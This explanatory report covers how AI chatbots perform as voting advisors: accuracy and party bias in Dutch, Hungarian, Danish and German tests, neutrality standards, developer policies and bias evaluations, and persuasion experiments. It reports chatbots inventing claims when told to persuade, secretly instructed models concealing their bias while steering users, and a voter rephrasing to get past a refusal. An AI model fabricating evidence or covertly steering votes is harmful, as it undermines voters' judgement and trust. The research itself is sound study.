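
The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the parliamentary election of October 2025. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it took statements from the voting advice applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas, built voter profiles that matched the parties' views, and asked each chatbot for its top three parties. It used 200 profiles for each party in parliament, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien,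 2025).

The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to the authority's press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Fifteen parties sat in parliament, so with equal numbers of profiles for each party, a perfect matcher would have put these two first only about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

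The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because the chatbots matched most of the profiles on each side of the spectrum to a single party. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick whatever party seems a safe choice on the voter's side, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. These two parties were also forecast to win the most seats. The largest left-wing party is a sensible guess at how someone with left-wing views will vote, but its size isn't evidence that it agrees with her. Prominence can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a young right-wing party with much less press coverage.

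The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, ran a smaller test before Hungary's April 2026 election. In March, researchers took each party's positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, presented them to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as a voter's own views, and asked whom to vote for. They repeated each request ten times. The preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), covers the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza.

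| System and profile | Answers that put the matching party first | Answers that mentioned Tisza at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the Tisza profile, half of ChatGPT's answers named the Democratic Coalition as a closest match, although polls suggested that small party had no real chance of passing the 5% threshold for seats. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. The full study, published in July, covered all five parties with national lists. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon writes that both systems often failed to pick the right party, but that the study does not claim the errors affected the election result.

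Repeating one profile ten times shows how stable the answers to that profile are, but not how well the systems would have matched other Tisza supporters. Still, chance can't explain why Gemini recognised Fidesz ten times and Tisza once. Outdated knowledge is a likely cause, because Tisza became a major party only in 2024 and every answer from both systems to its profile discussed parties that were not running. If so, the failure is weak evidence of political bias, and a chatbot that first looked up the parties on the ballot might avoid it.

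Danish researchers also found uneven recommendations. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, an April 2026 summary of their research brief, describes tests of models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The team built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style candidate questionnaire. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

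The team also had the models answer political questions themselves. Their answers were in the centre or left of centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. If the models had recommended the parties closest to their own answers, the Liberal Alliance would not have done so well. A test of a model's own opinions is therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

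### The German study

Atkinson and Saproza used real voters instead of party profiles: 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and answered a survey afterwards. The survey asked for their positions, from 1 to 11, on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received only these six numbers for each person and had to name one party.

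The researchers then used the weighted formula to score seven parties for each voter, taking party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on issue scales. Gemini named the party with the best score in just under 70% of cases.

They also compared Gemini's choice with the party each person had actually voted for. Gemini's choice scored better for just over half of people, scored worse for about 12%, and was the same party for just over a third. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most.

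The errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, about 1.5 times as often as the expert-based model did, and the Left Party to 2%, compared with the expert-based model's 5%. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert-based model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the Social Democrats to most of the people whom the expert-based model had matched with the Left Party. As in the Netherlands, the recommendations were usually for a party on the correct side of the political spectrum, but often for the wrong one.

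### Why the German verdict is milder

The Dutch authority concluded that chatbots are unsuitable for voting advice. Atkinson and Saproza call their results encouraging, though they also warn of bias. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. The Dutch and Hungarian tests measured whether a chatbot named the right party. Atkinson and Saproza also measured how much worse the chatbot's choice was than the best one, and whether it was better than the voter's own choice.

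The two approaches treat near misses very differently. Suppose the example above had a third party, C, with positions of 3, 4 and 4 and therefore a score of −13. A chatbot that recommended B (−16) and one that recommended A (−25) would both fail an exact-match test, but the first recommendation would score three points below the best match and the second would score twelve points below it.

A system's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of voters in the test. A system that is always right about the supporters of four large parties, who make up 80% of the electorate, and always wrong about the supporters of eight small ones would be right for 80% of real voters, but for only a third of the profiles in a test with equal numbers for all twelve parties. A chatbot that neglects small parties will therefore score much higher in a survey of the electorate than in a test like the Dutch one.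 The Dutch result is more relevant to someone whose views match a small party.

Gemini also had an easier task in the German study. It received numbers for three issues and their importance and had to name a party. The Hungarian researchers wrote as a voter might, listing views and asking for advice. Liberties criticises both systems for treating all issues as equally important, but its requests did not include any priorities, which a good advisor would have asked for. The studies also used different models months apart, so some of the improvement may be real progress.

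### What the benchmarks leave out

The German result covers only three issues. A conservative who wants strict limits on immigration may still refuse to vote for the AfD because of its attitude to democratic institutions or Russia. The formula would count her vote for the CDU/CSU as a poor match and a recommendation of the AfD as an improvement. Any competent matcher that uses only three issues should beat real voters on those three, because the voters were also considering other things. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and present the comparison as a first test.

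The party positions are uncertain too. If Gemini placed the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts did, it would recommend the AfD to more voters who want strict limits. Atkinson and Saproza suggest this as one explanation of the excess. They also suggest the heavy coverage of the AfD in the text that models learn from, which would be a distortion rather than a disagreement about where a party stands. The recommendations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

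Questionnaires also have weaknesses. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who does not understand 10 of the 38 statements in the German Wahl-O-Mat will answer those ten at random. The application then calculates a precise match from partly meaningless answers. A chatbot can explain the terms before the voter answers. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards.

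The issues must also be ones the winners can act on. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI-made voting aids asked about matters outside the councils' powers and listed parties that did not exist. The creator of one, keus.nl, took it offline, according to a memo from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK), *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

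None of these benchmarks gives credit for tactical advice. A Hungarian voter who agreed most with the Democratic Coalition could still have done better to vote for Tisza, which could actually remove the government. Simon reports that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini barely covered such considerations, but the formula leaves them out as well. It would also not have accounted for Mia Taylor's aim in Los Angeles, which was to keep Spencer Pratt out of the top two.

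### Different answers to identical questions

Unlike questionnaires that use a fixed formula, chatbots often give different results for the same answers. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated their whole test, Gemini named the same party for 85% of the respondents. The other 15%, about 900 people, would have received different advice depending on the run. But each party's share of the recommendations and the rate of agreement with the expert-based model were practically the same in both runs.

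Some of this variation is harmless. If a system alternates between two parties that are nearly tied, with scores of −16 and −17, a voter who asks several times may learn that both suit her. Asking several times can't correct the tilt towards the AfD, because that tilt appeared in both runs.

The Hungarian results look more worrying. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT gave the Socialist party a match of 25–35% one time and 60–70% another, although neither the voter's views nor the party's had changed. The systems often warned that they could not calculate an exact match, then gave percentages anyway. A voter who asked only once could not have known how unstable the figure was.

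Atkinson and Saproza point out that people will often ask for advice in an account that holds their earlier conversations, which can affect the answer. The advice could fit better if the voter has already explained that she rents her flat and worries about the cost, but it could fit worse if the system infers her politics from her job or town and gives these guesses more weight than what she says.

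### What changes for a ballot measure

To match a voter with a party, a system needs to know where the party stands. To match her with a vote on a measure, it has to predict what the measure would change and then judge whether she would want those changes. The corresponding formula is:

score of a Yes vote = Σ (importance of the issue × expected change in the direction the voter wants)

A positive total favours Yes and a negative one favours No. For example, a Swiss voter might have wanted lower rents but also wanted to keep the EU treaties, giving rents an importance of 3 and the treaties 5. If the population initiative would have improved housing by two points on her scale, and losing the treaties would have worsened her position by four, her total is 3 × 2 − 5 × 4 × p, or 6 − 20p, where p is the probability of losing the treaties.

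If p is 20%, the score is +2 and she should vote Yes; if it is 40%, the score is −2 and she should vote No. Two advisors could understand her priorities perfectly and still give opposite advice, because one expected the population to pass 10 million and the other did not. The forecast would make no difference to a voter who gave rents an importance of 5 and the treaties 2, because her score would be 10 − 8p, which is positive at any probability. The first voter would learn more from being told that her vote depends on whether the risk is above 30% than from a plain Yes or No.

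Errors also do more harm on a ballot measure than in a choice between parties. If Gemini steers a voter to the wrong party on her side of the spectrum, her vote still supports much of what she wants. A measure has only two options, so if she follows a wrong recommendation, she votes against her own view.

Agreement rates are also less informative for ballot measures, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. A system that worked out only 40% of cases and flipped a coin for the rest would be right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. With seven parties, it would have to work out 65% of cases and guess at random on the rest to reach 70%. The agreement rate that Atkinson and Saproza found encouraging would be poor on a ballot measure. It might not beat unaided voters, since about three in four people in the San Diego survey on Proposition 7 voted in line with their stated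 preference.

Ballot measures have no direct equivalent of the pull towards well-known parties, since every measure offers the same two answers. A system could still favour whichever side dominates its sources. Tactical questions are rarer but still arise. In California, if two successful initiatives conflict, the one with more votes prevails. In 1988, a voter who preferred Ralph Nader's insurance initiative but also found the industry's acceptable therefore had a reason to vote No on the industry's. A system that matched her views with each measure separately would miss this.

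No published study appears to have tested fit on ballot measures, but auditors could do so by testing separately how systems weigh a measure's effects and how they forecast them. In the first test, auditors could give every system the same list of effects, such as the cost estimates in an official guide, and change only the voter's priorities. The advice should switch between Yes and No whenever the weighted total of the effects changes sign, and only then. In the second test, they could hold the priorities constant and have each system supply its own forecast, to see how often different forecasts lead to different advice. A system that passed only the first test would apply voters' priorities well enough, but voters could not yet rely on its Yes or No.

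## Neutrality: what an even-handed answer would be

A system that applies each voter's own priorities will advise some to vote Yes on a measure and others to vote No. Some people would call that neutral because the system favours nobody's values. Others would say that a neutral system should never recommend a vote.

### Five standards and one rent cap

Suppose a city votes on a measure that would limit rent increases to 3% a year for every flat, including those in new buildings and those that change tenants. Most economists expect such a cap to reduce construction, while existing tenants would gain security. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019), Diamond, McQuade and Qian found a similar trade-off after San Francisco extended rent control to small older buildings in 1994. Tenants in those buildings became more likely to stay, but their landlords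 cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, partly by selling to owner-occupiers.

A tenant asks a chatbot how she should vote on the cap. The answer depends on which standard of neutrality the system follows.

| Standard | Rule | What the system would say |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Recommend nothing | "I can't tell you how to vote. The city's official guide explains the measure." |
| Equal space | Give both sides the same length and prominence | "Supporters say the cap would protect tenants from sudden increases. Opponents say the cap would discourage developers from building flats." |
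| Mirrored questions | Handle opposite requests with equal care | If asked for the case for Yes: "Families could stay near their jobs and schools." If asked for the case for No: "People still looking for a flat would find fewer." |
| Evidence | Give each claim the weight that research supports | "Most economists expect less building. Existing tenants would gain security. The number of flats lost is uncertain." |
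| The voter's values | Apply her stated priorities to the likely effects | "You put staying in your flat first, so Yes fits better. If you cared more about future tenants, No would." |

Giving both sides equal space conflicts with following the evidence when one side makes a weak claim. If supporters say that the cap would increase building, an answer that does this may make their claim seem as likely as economists' forecast that the cap would reduce building. But following the evidence can also mislead, because economists' agreement on that forecast does not settle whether security for tenants is worth the loss. If an answer gave 80% of its space to the loss of building because 80% of economists predicted it, it would treat a forecast as a judgment on how to vote.

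The mirrored-questions standard permits one-sided answers. A system can meet it by writing a passionate essay for the cap and an equally passionate one against it, even though each voter may read only one of them. A system can also meet it by refusing both requests, which helps neither voter.

An AI advisor can combine evidence with each voter's values, so the same forecast can lead to opposite advice. Suppose research suggests that the cap would improve security by three points on a voter's scale and worsen the housing supply by two. A voter who gives security an importance of 5 and supply 2 gets a score of 5 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 11, which favours Yes. A voter with the opposite priorities gets 2 × 3 − 5 × 2 = −4, which favours No. The danger is that the system will not give a voter a good argument against her priorities, even if she has never heard one.

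The right standard depends on what the voter asks. If she asks what the cap would do, evidence matters most. If she asks what each camp says, equal space is a sensible default. If she asks which vote fits her views, only the standard based on her values is suitable.

Even the choice between "rent cap", "rent control" and "rent stabilisation" can favour a side. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, because its training data, design and users all introduce bias and because people disagree about what neutrality means. They adopt Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing to answer or presenting several reasonable views. Others apply to a whole system, or to a market in which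 people can choose between systems with different leanings.

Degrees of neutrality are hard to compare when the standards conflict. If a developer adds research on building to an answer and halves the supporters' paragraph, the answer moves closer to the evidence standard but further from the equal-space standard. Developers still have to choose a standard, and voters can judge that choice only if developers publish it.

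### How official guides try to secure balance

Official guides resolve some of these conflicts through procedure. In California, the attorney general writes a measure's title and summary, and the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office writes the analysis. Each side gets up to 500 words for its argument and 250 for a rebuttal. Voters then have 20 days to ask a court to correct false or misleading text before the guide goes to print.

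These rules do not remove every slant, because the attorney general is an elected politician and the title comes first. In 2018, supporters of a measure to repeal a fuel tax increase were angry that its title began with the road repair funding it would eliminate. Oregon's neutral explanatory statements come from a committee of two supporters, two opponents and a fifth member, whom the other four normally choose.

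Swiss law requires the government's explanation to be brief and objective and to take account of the views of significant minorities. The booklet must also give supporters and opponents equal space, as Swissinfo notes. It also prints an official recommendation, which doesn't meet the refusal standard, but readers can see who is making it.

Equal space did not prevent a serious error in the booklet for a 2016 initiative on the taxation of married couples. The government wrote that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid more tax than they would if unmarried, but later raised the figure to 454,000. The initiative had lost with 49.2% in favour, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote. The court could review the error because every voter had received the same text, whereas chatbot answers can vary from voter to voter.

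### The argument for refusing to recommend

The case for refusal has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Millions of people use the same few AI systems, so a slant in their recommendations could decide a close vote.
2. Voters and outside auditors can't reliably detect such a slant, and even the company may not know of it.
3. Voters should reach their own conclusions, and a recommendation tempts them to skip that work.
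4. An AI system can provide facts and arguments without recommending a vote, so refusal costs voters little.
5. AI systems should therefore not recommend how to vote.

The concern about scale is realistic even at current levels of use. In October 2026, 8% of American adults consulted chatbots for election information. If the same share of voters did so before a public vote, a slant that moved 7% of those voters from Yes to No would reverse a Yes win of 50.5% to 49.5%.

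A slant of that size is hard to detect. If auditors tested 200 voter profiles, their estimate of how often the system recommends Yes would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 20,000 profiles, it would be less than one point. But auditors would also need to know how often a fair system would recommend Yes, which, for the rent cap, depends on a disputed forecast.

The concern about independence would remain even if the system had no slant. A voter who reads two arguments has to decide which is better, but she can copy a recommendation without thinking about the measure. Brazil bans AI voting recommendations, so systems there are legally required to refuse to give them.

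The weakest premise in the case for refusal is that voters lose little when an AI declines to advise them. People who already follow politics can read endorsements or use a voting advice application, and Atkinson and Saproza cite research showing that the heaviest users of these applications are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. In their own German party study, the predicted benefit from Gemini's advice was largest for people with little interest in politics. Refusal would therefore be a greater loss for less informed voters. Defenders of refusal can reply that these voters are also the least likely to notice bad advice. The German result also comes from a party election, so it is weak evidence about ballot measures.

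People can also get around a refusal by rephrasing the question. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even if users asked explicitly. Atkinson and Saproza found the models they tested usually recommended a party when pressed. The Los Angeles voter got past Claude's refusal by stating her politics and her aim. A refusal of this kind mainly stops people who give up after the first answer. It may still help, because a voter who has to state her criteria to get a recommendation must first think about what she wants.

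A system can refuse to recommend a vote and still steer the voter. For example, it might decline to take sides on a rent cap but dwell on how the cap could reduce construction. The refusal makes the rest of the answer look impartial. People resist a chatbot's arguments more when they think it is biased, so hidden steering could influence them more than an open recommendation would. But a system that recommends a vote can also slant its facts, and refusing to recommend one removes at least the most direct form of influence.

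The argument for refusing to advise is convincing when the system would be giving a verdict nobody asked for, or the same verdict to everybody. It is much weaker when the system applies priorities that the voter has stated herself, as long as it shows the forecast behind its advice. The voter could then see that a different forecast or a different priority would change her vote. She would not learn that from a refusal followed by two lists of arguments.

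### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counts both selective emphasis and refusal to engage with controversial topics as steering. A chatbot would comply if it explained the rent cap without recommending a vote, but might not if it only referred the voter to the official guide.

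On most moral questions, the model should by default give context without taking a stance. When views differ, it should present the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These criteria can conflict. If 60% of residents favour the rent cap but 80% of economists expect it to reduce building, the rule does not settle how much space each side should get.

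OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) describes a new structure with five values, including honesty and human agency. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). Objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they prefer, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new rules.

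The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. But the revision also tells the model to use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand people's preferences. If ChatGPT remembers that a voter rents her flat, it can explain how the cap would affect tenants, but it would be guessing her politics if it assumed from this that she supports the cap.

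OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a ballot measure. These bans restrict campaigns, but they don't determine what ChatGPT should tell an undecided voter about the rent cap.

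Anthropic puts more emphasis on equal treatment of opposing views. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms and describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. Anthropic has also trained Claude not to offer personal opinions on controversial subjects such as abortion and gun control. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards, so a ballot helper that runs on Claude may behave differently from Anthropic's app.

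Google's guidelines for Gemini favour presenting several viewpoints on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. Google's search engine answers many election questions with links only, which is closer to refusing.

Elon Musk says that xAI wants Grok to seek the truth above all, which is closest to the evidence standard. In its published instructions in July 2025, xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The instruction about the media shows how a developer's view of which sources to trust can bias an answer before the system weighs any evidence.

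### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked to, and refusing to engage without good reason.

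On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower scores mean more objective answers, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in a tenth of the political responses. The test also leaves out web search, which chatbots need for recent ballot measures. The journalist Benj Edwards objects in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025)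 that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults work as a rough definition, but they mostly concern the model's manner. An answer about the rent cap could avoid all five and still give a false figure for how much construction the cap would prevent.

Anthropic's test comes closest to the mirrored-questions standard. It used 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as asking for an essay in favour of a policy and then for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as similar. It ran Gemini and GPT-5 without the standing instructions that their consumer apps add, which may have affected their scores.

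The results also confirm that a model can treat mirrored requests equally without covering both sides in each answer. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 acknowledged them at similar rates, 35% and 31%, although their even-handedness scores were 28 points apart. Many of the requests were for one-sided essays, so leaving out the other side was not always a fault.

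Because Claude was used to grade Claude, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. But graders can agree and still miss a problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

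Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). That campaign gives AI companies a reason to want a good score, though Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. The test covers mainly American politics and only one response at a time. It also doesn't measure whether the arguments are true. Two equally thorough essays on the rent cap could pass even if both relied on invented figures.

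Models do not always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against published rules, using AI models as judges. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but less often with some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. The models in all these tests are at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems voters use now.

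Voters' judgements of neutrality can also differ from developers' measurements. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in answers from popular models. When the researchers prompted many of the models to be more neutral, more users trusted the answers. Trust is a useful sign that people on both sides feel fairly treated, but developers should not make it their only target, because some tenants would trust an answer about the rent cap more if it left out the economists' forecast.

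## Persuasion: how far conversations with AI systems change votes

Since 2024, researchers have measured many times how much a chatbot's slant changes people's votes, mostly by telling the chatbot to argue for one side. A voter who asks ChatGPT about a school bond is normally using a chatbot that has no such instruction, so the largest published effects do not describe her situation.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

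In November 2024, Massachusetts voted on Question 4, which would have decriminalised the personal use and home growing of five psychedelics, including psilocybin, and allowed licensed centres to offer therapy with them, according to Filter's *Massachusetts Voters Reject Psychedelic Legalization Measure*. A chatbot informs a voter if it explains these terms because she asked, without favouring either side. It persuades her if it argues for Yes with reasons she can examine, such as the possible benefits for traumatised veterans. It manipulates her if it wins her vote by undermining her judgement, for instance by inventing a study, omitting a risk she has said she cares about or posing as neutral.

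One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would last if the voter learned how it worked. An argument about veterans may still convince her after she learns that a campaign wrote it, but a made-up study will not convince her once she knows it is made up.

Informing people can also change many votes. Stanford Impact Labs reports that in the Stanford experiment, people who used an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than the comparison group did. Most people would welcome that change. It is unclear how BallotBot, the Californian voting assistant, affected which way people voted.

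Informing is hard to distinguish from persuading when a campaign runs the chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the US and the UK, describes an informational campaign chatbot as one that answers questions about the campaign's positions and leaves the voter to decide. Even if every answer were true, the voter would hear only what the campaign wanted to discuss.

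### The Massachusetts experiment and three national elections

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports persuasion experiments on Question 4 and in three national elections. In the American presidential experiment, participants rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100 and explained their preference. They then spent about six minutes talking with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, and rated the candidates again. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random and told it to be polite, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

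The Massachusetts experiment used a similar design with 500 people and produced the largest shift of the four, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the average change at roughly 10 to 14 points. Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025) reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for legalisation, and that support among proponents fell considerably when it argued against.

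| Vote | Participants | Shift on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 among opposition voters |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 among opposition voters |
| Massachusetts Question 4, 2024 | 500 | Roughly 10 to 14 on average |

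The Cornell University release by Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the pro-Trump effect at 1.51 points, while Czarnek told Polskie Radio it was 2.3. Both figures are much smaller than the effect on Question 4.

Professionally produced video advertisements move opinions on policy issues by about 4.5 points, according to the researchers. The chatbots' effect in Massachusetts was therefore two to three times as large. The size of that effect is less certain than the sizes found in the national experiments, because the Massachusetts experiment had only 500 participants and two directions of argument.

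Voters may be easier to persuade on ballot measures because they know less about them and have weaker party cues. In a Massachusetts poll taken three weeks before the vote, 43% supported Question 4, 43% opposed it and 14% chose neither side (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Poll finds 4 of 5 ballot questions have strong support*, 2024). But the effects were also large in Canada and Poland, where the contests were between parties or candidates. The small American effect may be due as much to unusually fixed opinions about Trump and Harris as to the type of contest.

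A person's support can shift without changing their vote. Someone who moves 14 points, from 20 to 34 on the scale, will probably still vote No. In the American presidential experiment, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. However, Waldron reports that voting intentions in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 percentage points.

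About a third of the effect in the presidential experiment remained a month later. The effect on opinions about Question 4 could have faded faster, because people had thought less about the question, or more slowly, because they heard fewer opposing messages.

### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues prevented them from using these, the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half.

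Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving many facts. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while one told to concentrate on facts moved them by 10.6.

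Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers varied the strategies, not the number of claims directly, so this does not prove that another claim will always add 0.30 points, but it fits the rest of their results. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation and shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about five of the 6.5 extra points.

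The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An AI system, validated with the help of human fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But only 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

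David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that a chatbot starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate evidence. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the additional persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A one-sided chatbot can therefore be very persuasive with true claims alone, and an audit that checks only factual accuracy would miss its influence.

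Adapting arguments to personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Special training increased it more. A small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model chose its most persuasive replies, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign could run such a model itself, so OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages would not stop it.

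These models are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI also beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations. Current systems are therefore very persuasive advocates, but we can't infer from this how much they influence someone who asks for neutral help.

### Systems without instructions to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an early test of that question, Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3. A control group answered political questions instead. The researchers did not tell the models to support either candidate, but Biden's lead in voting choices among those who talked to a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. If the change came from people switching from Trump to Biden, about two in every hundred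 participants switched.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), by Fisher and colleagues, tested the effect of secretly instructing some models to hold strong left-wing or right-wing views and conceal them. In one task, participants divided $100 of public money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants' decisions moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party. Because the bias was deliberate, the experiment does not show how strongly an ordinary chatbot leans.

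A more recent experiment suggests that a model's ordinary political leanings also influence voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a language model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. It also compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strong left-wing positions on some topics offset strong right-wing positions on others. A ballot measure usually concerns one topic, so this balance would not protect a voter who asks about rent control or drug policy.

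AI systems can also influence voters without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary.

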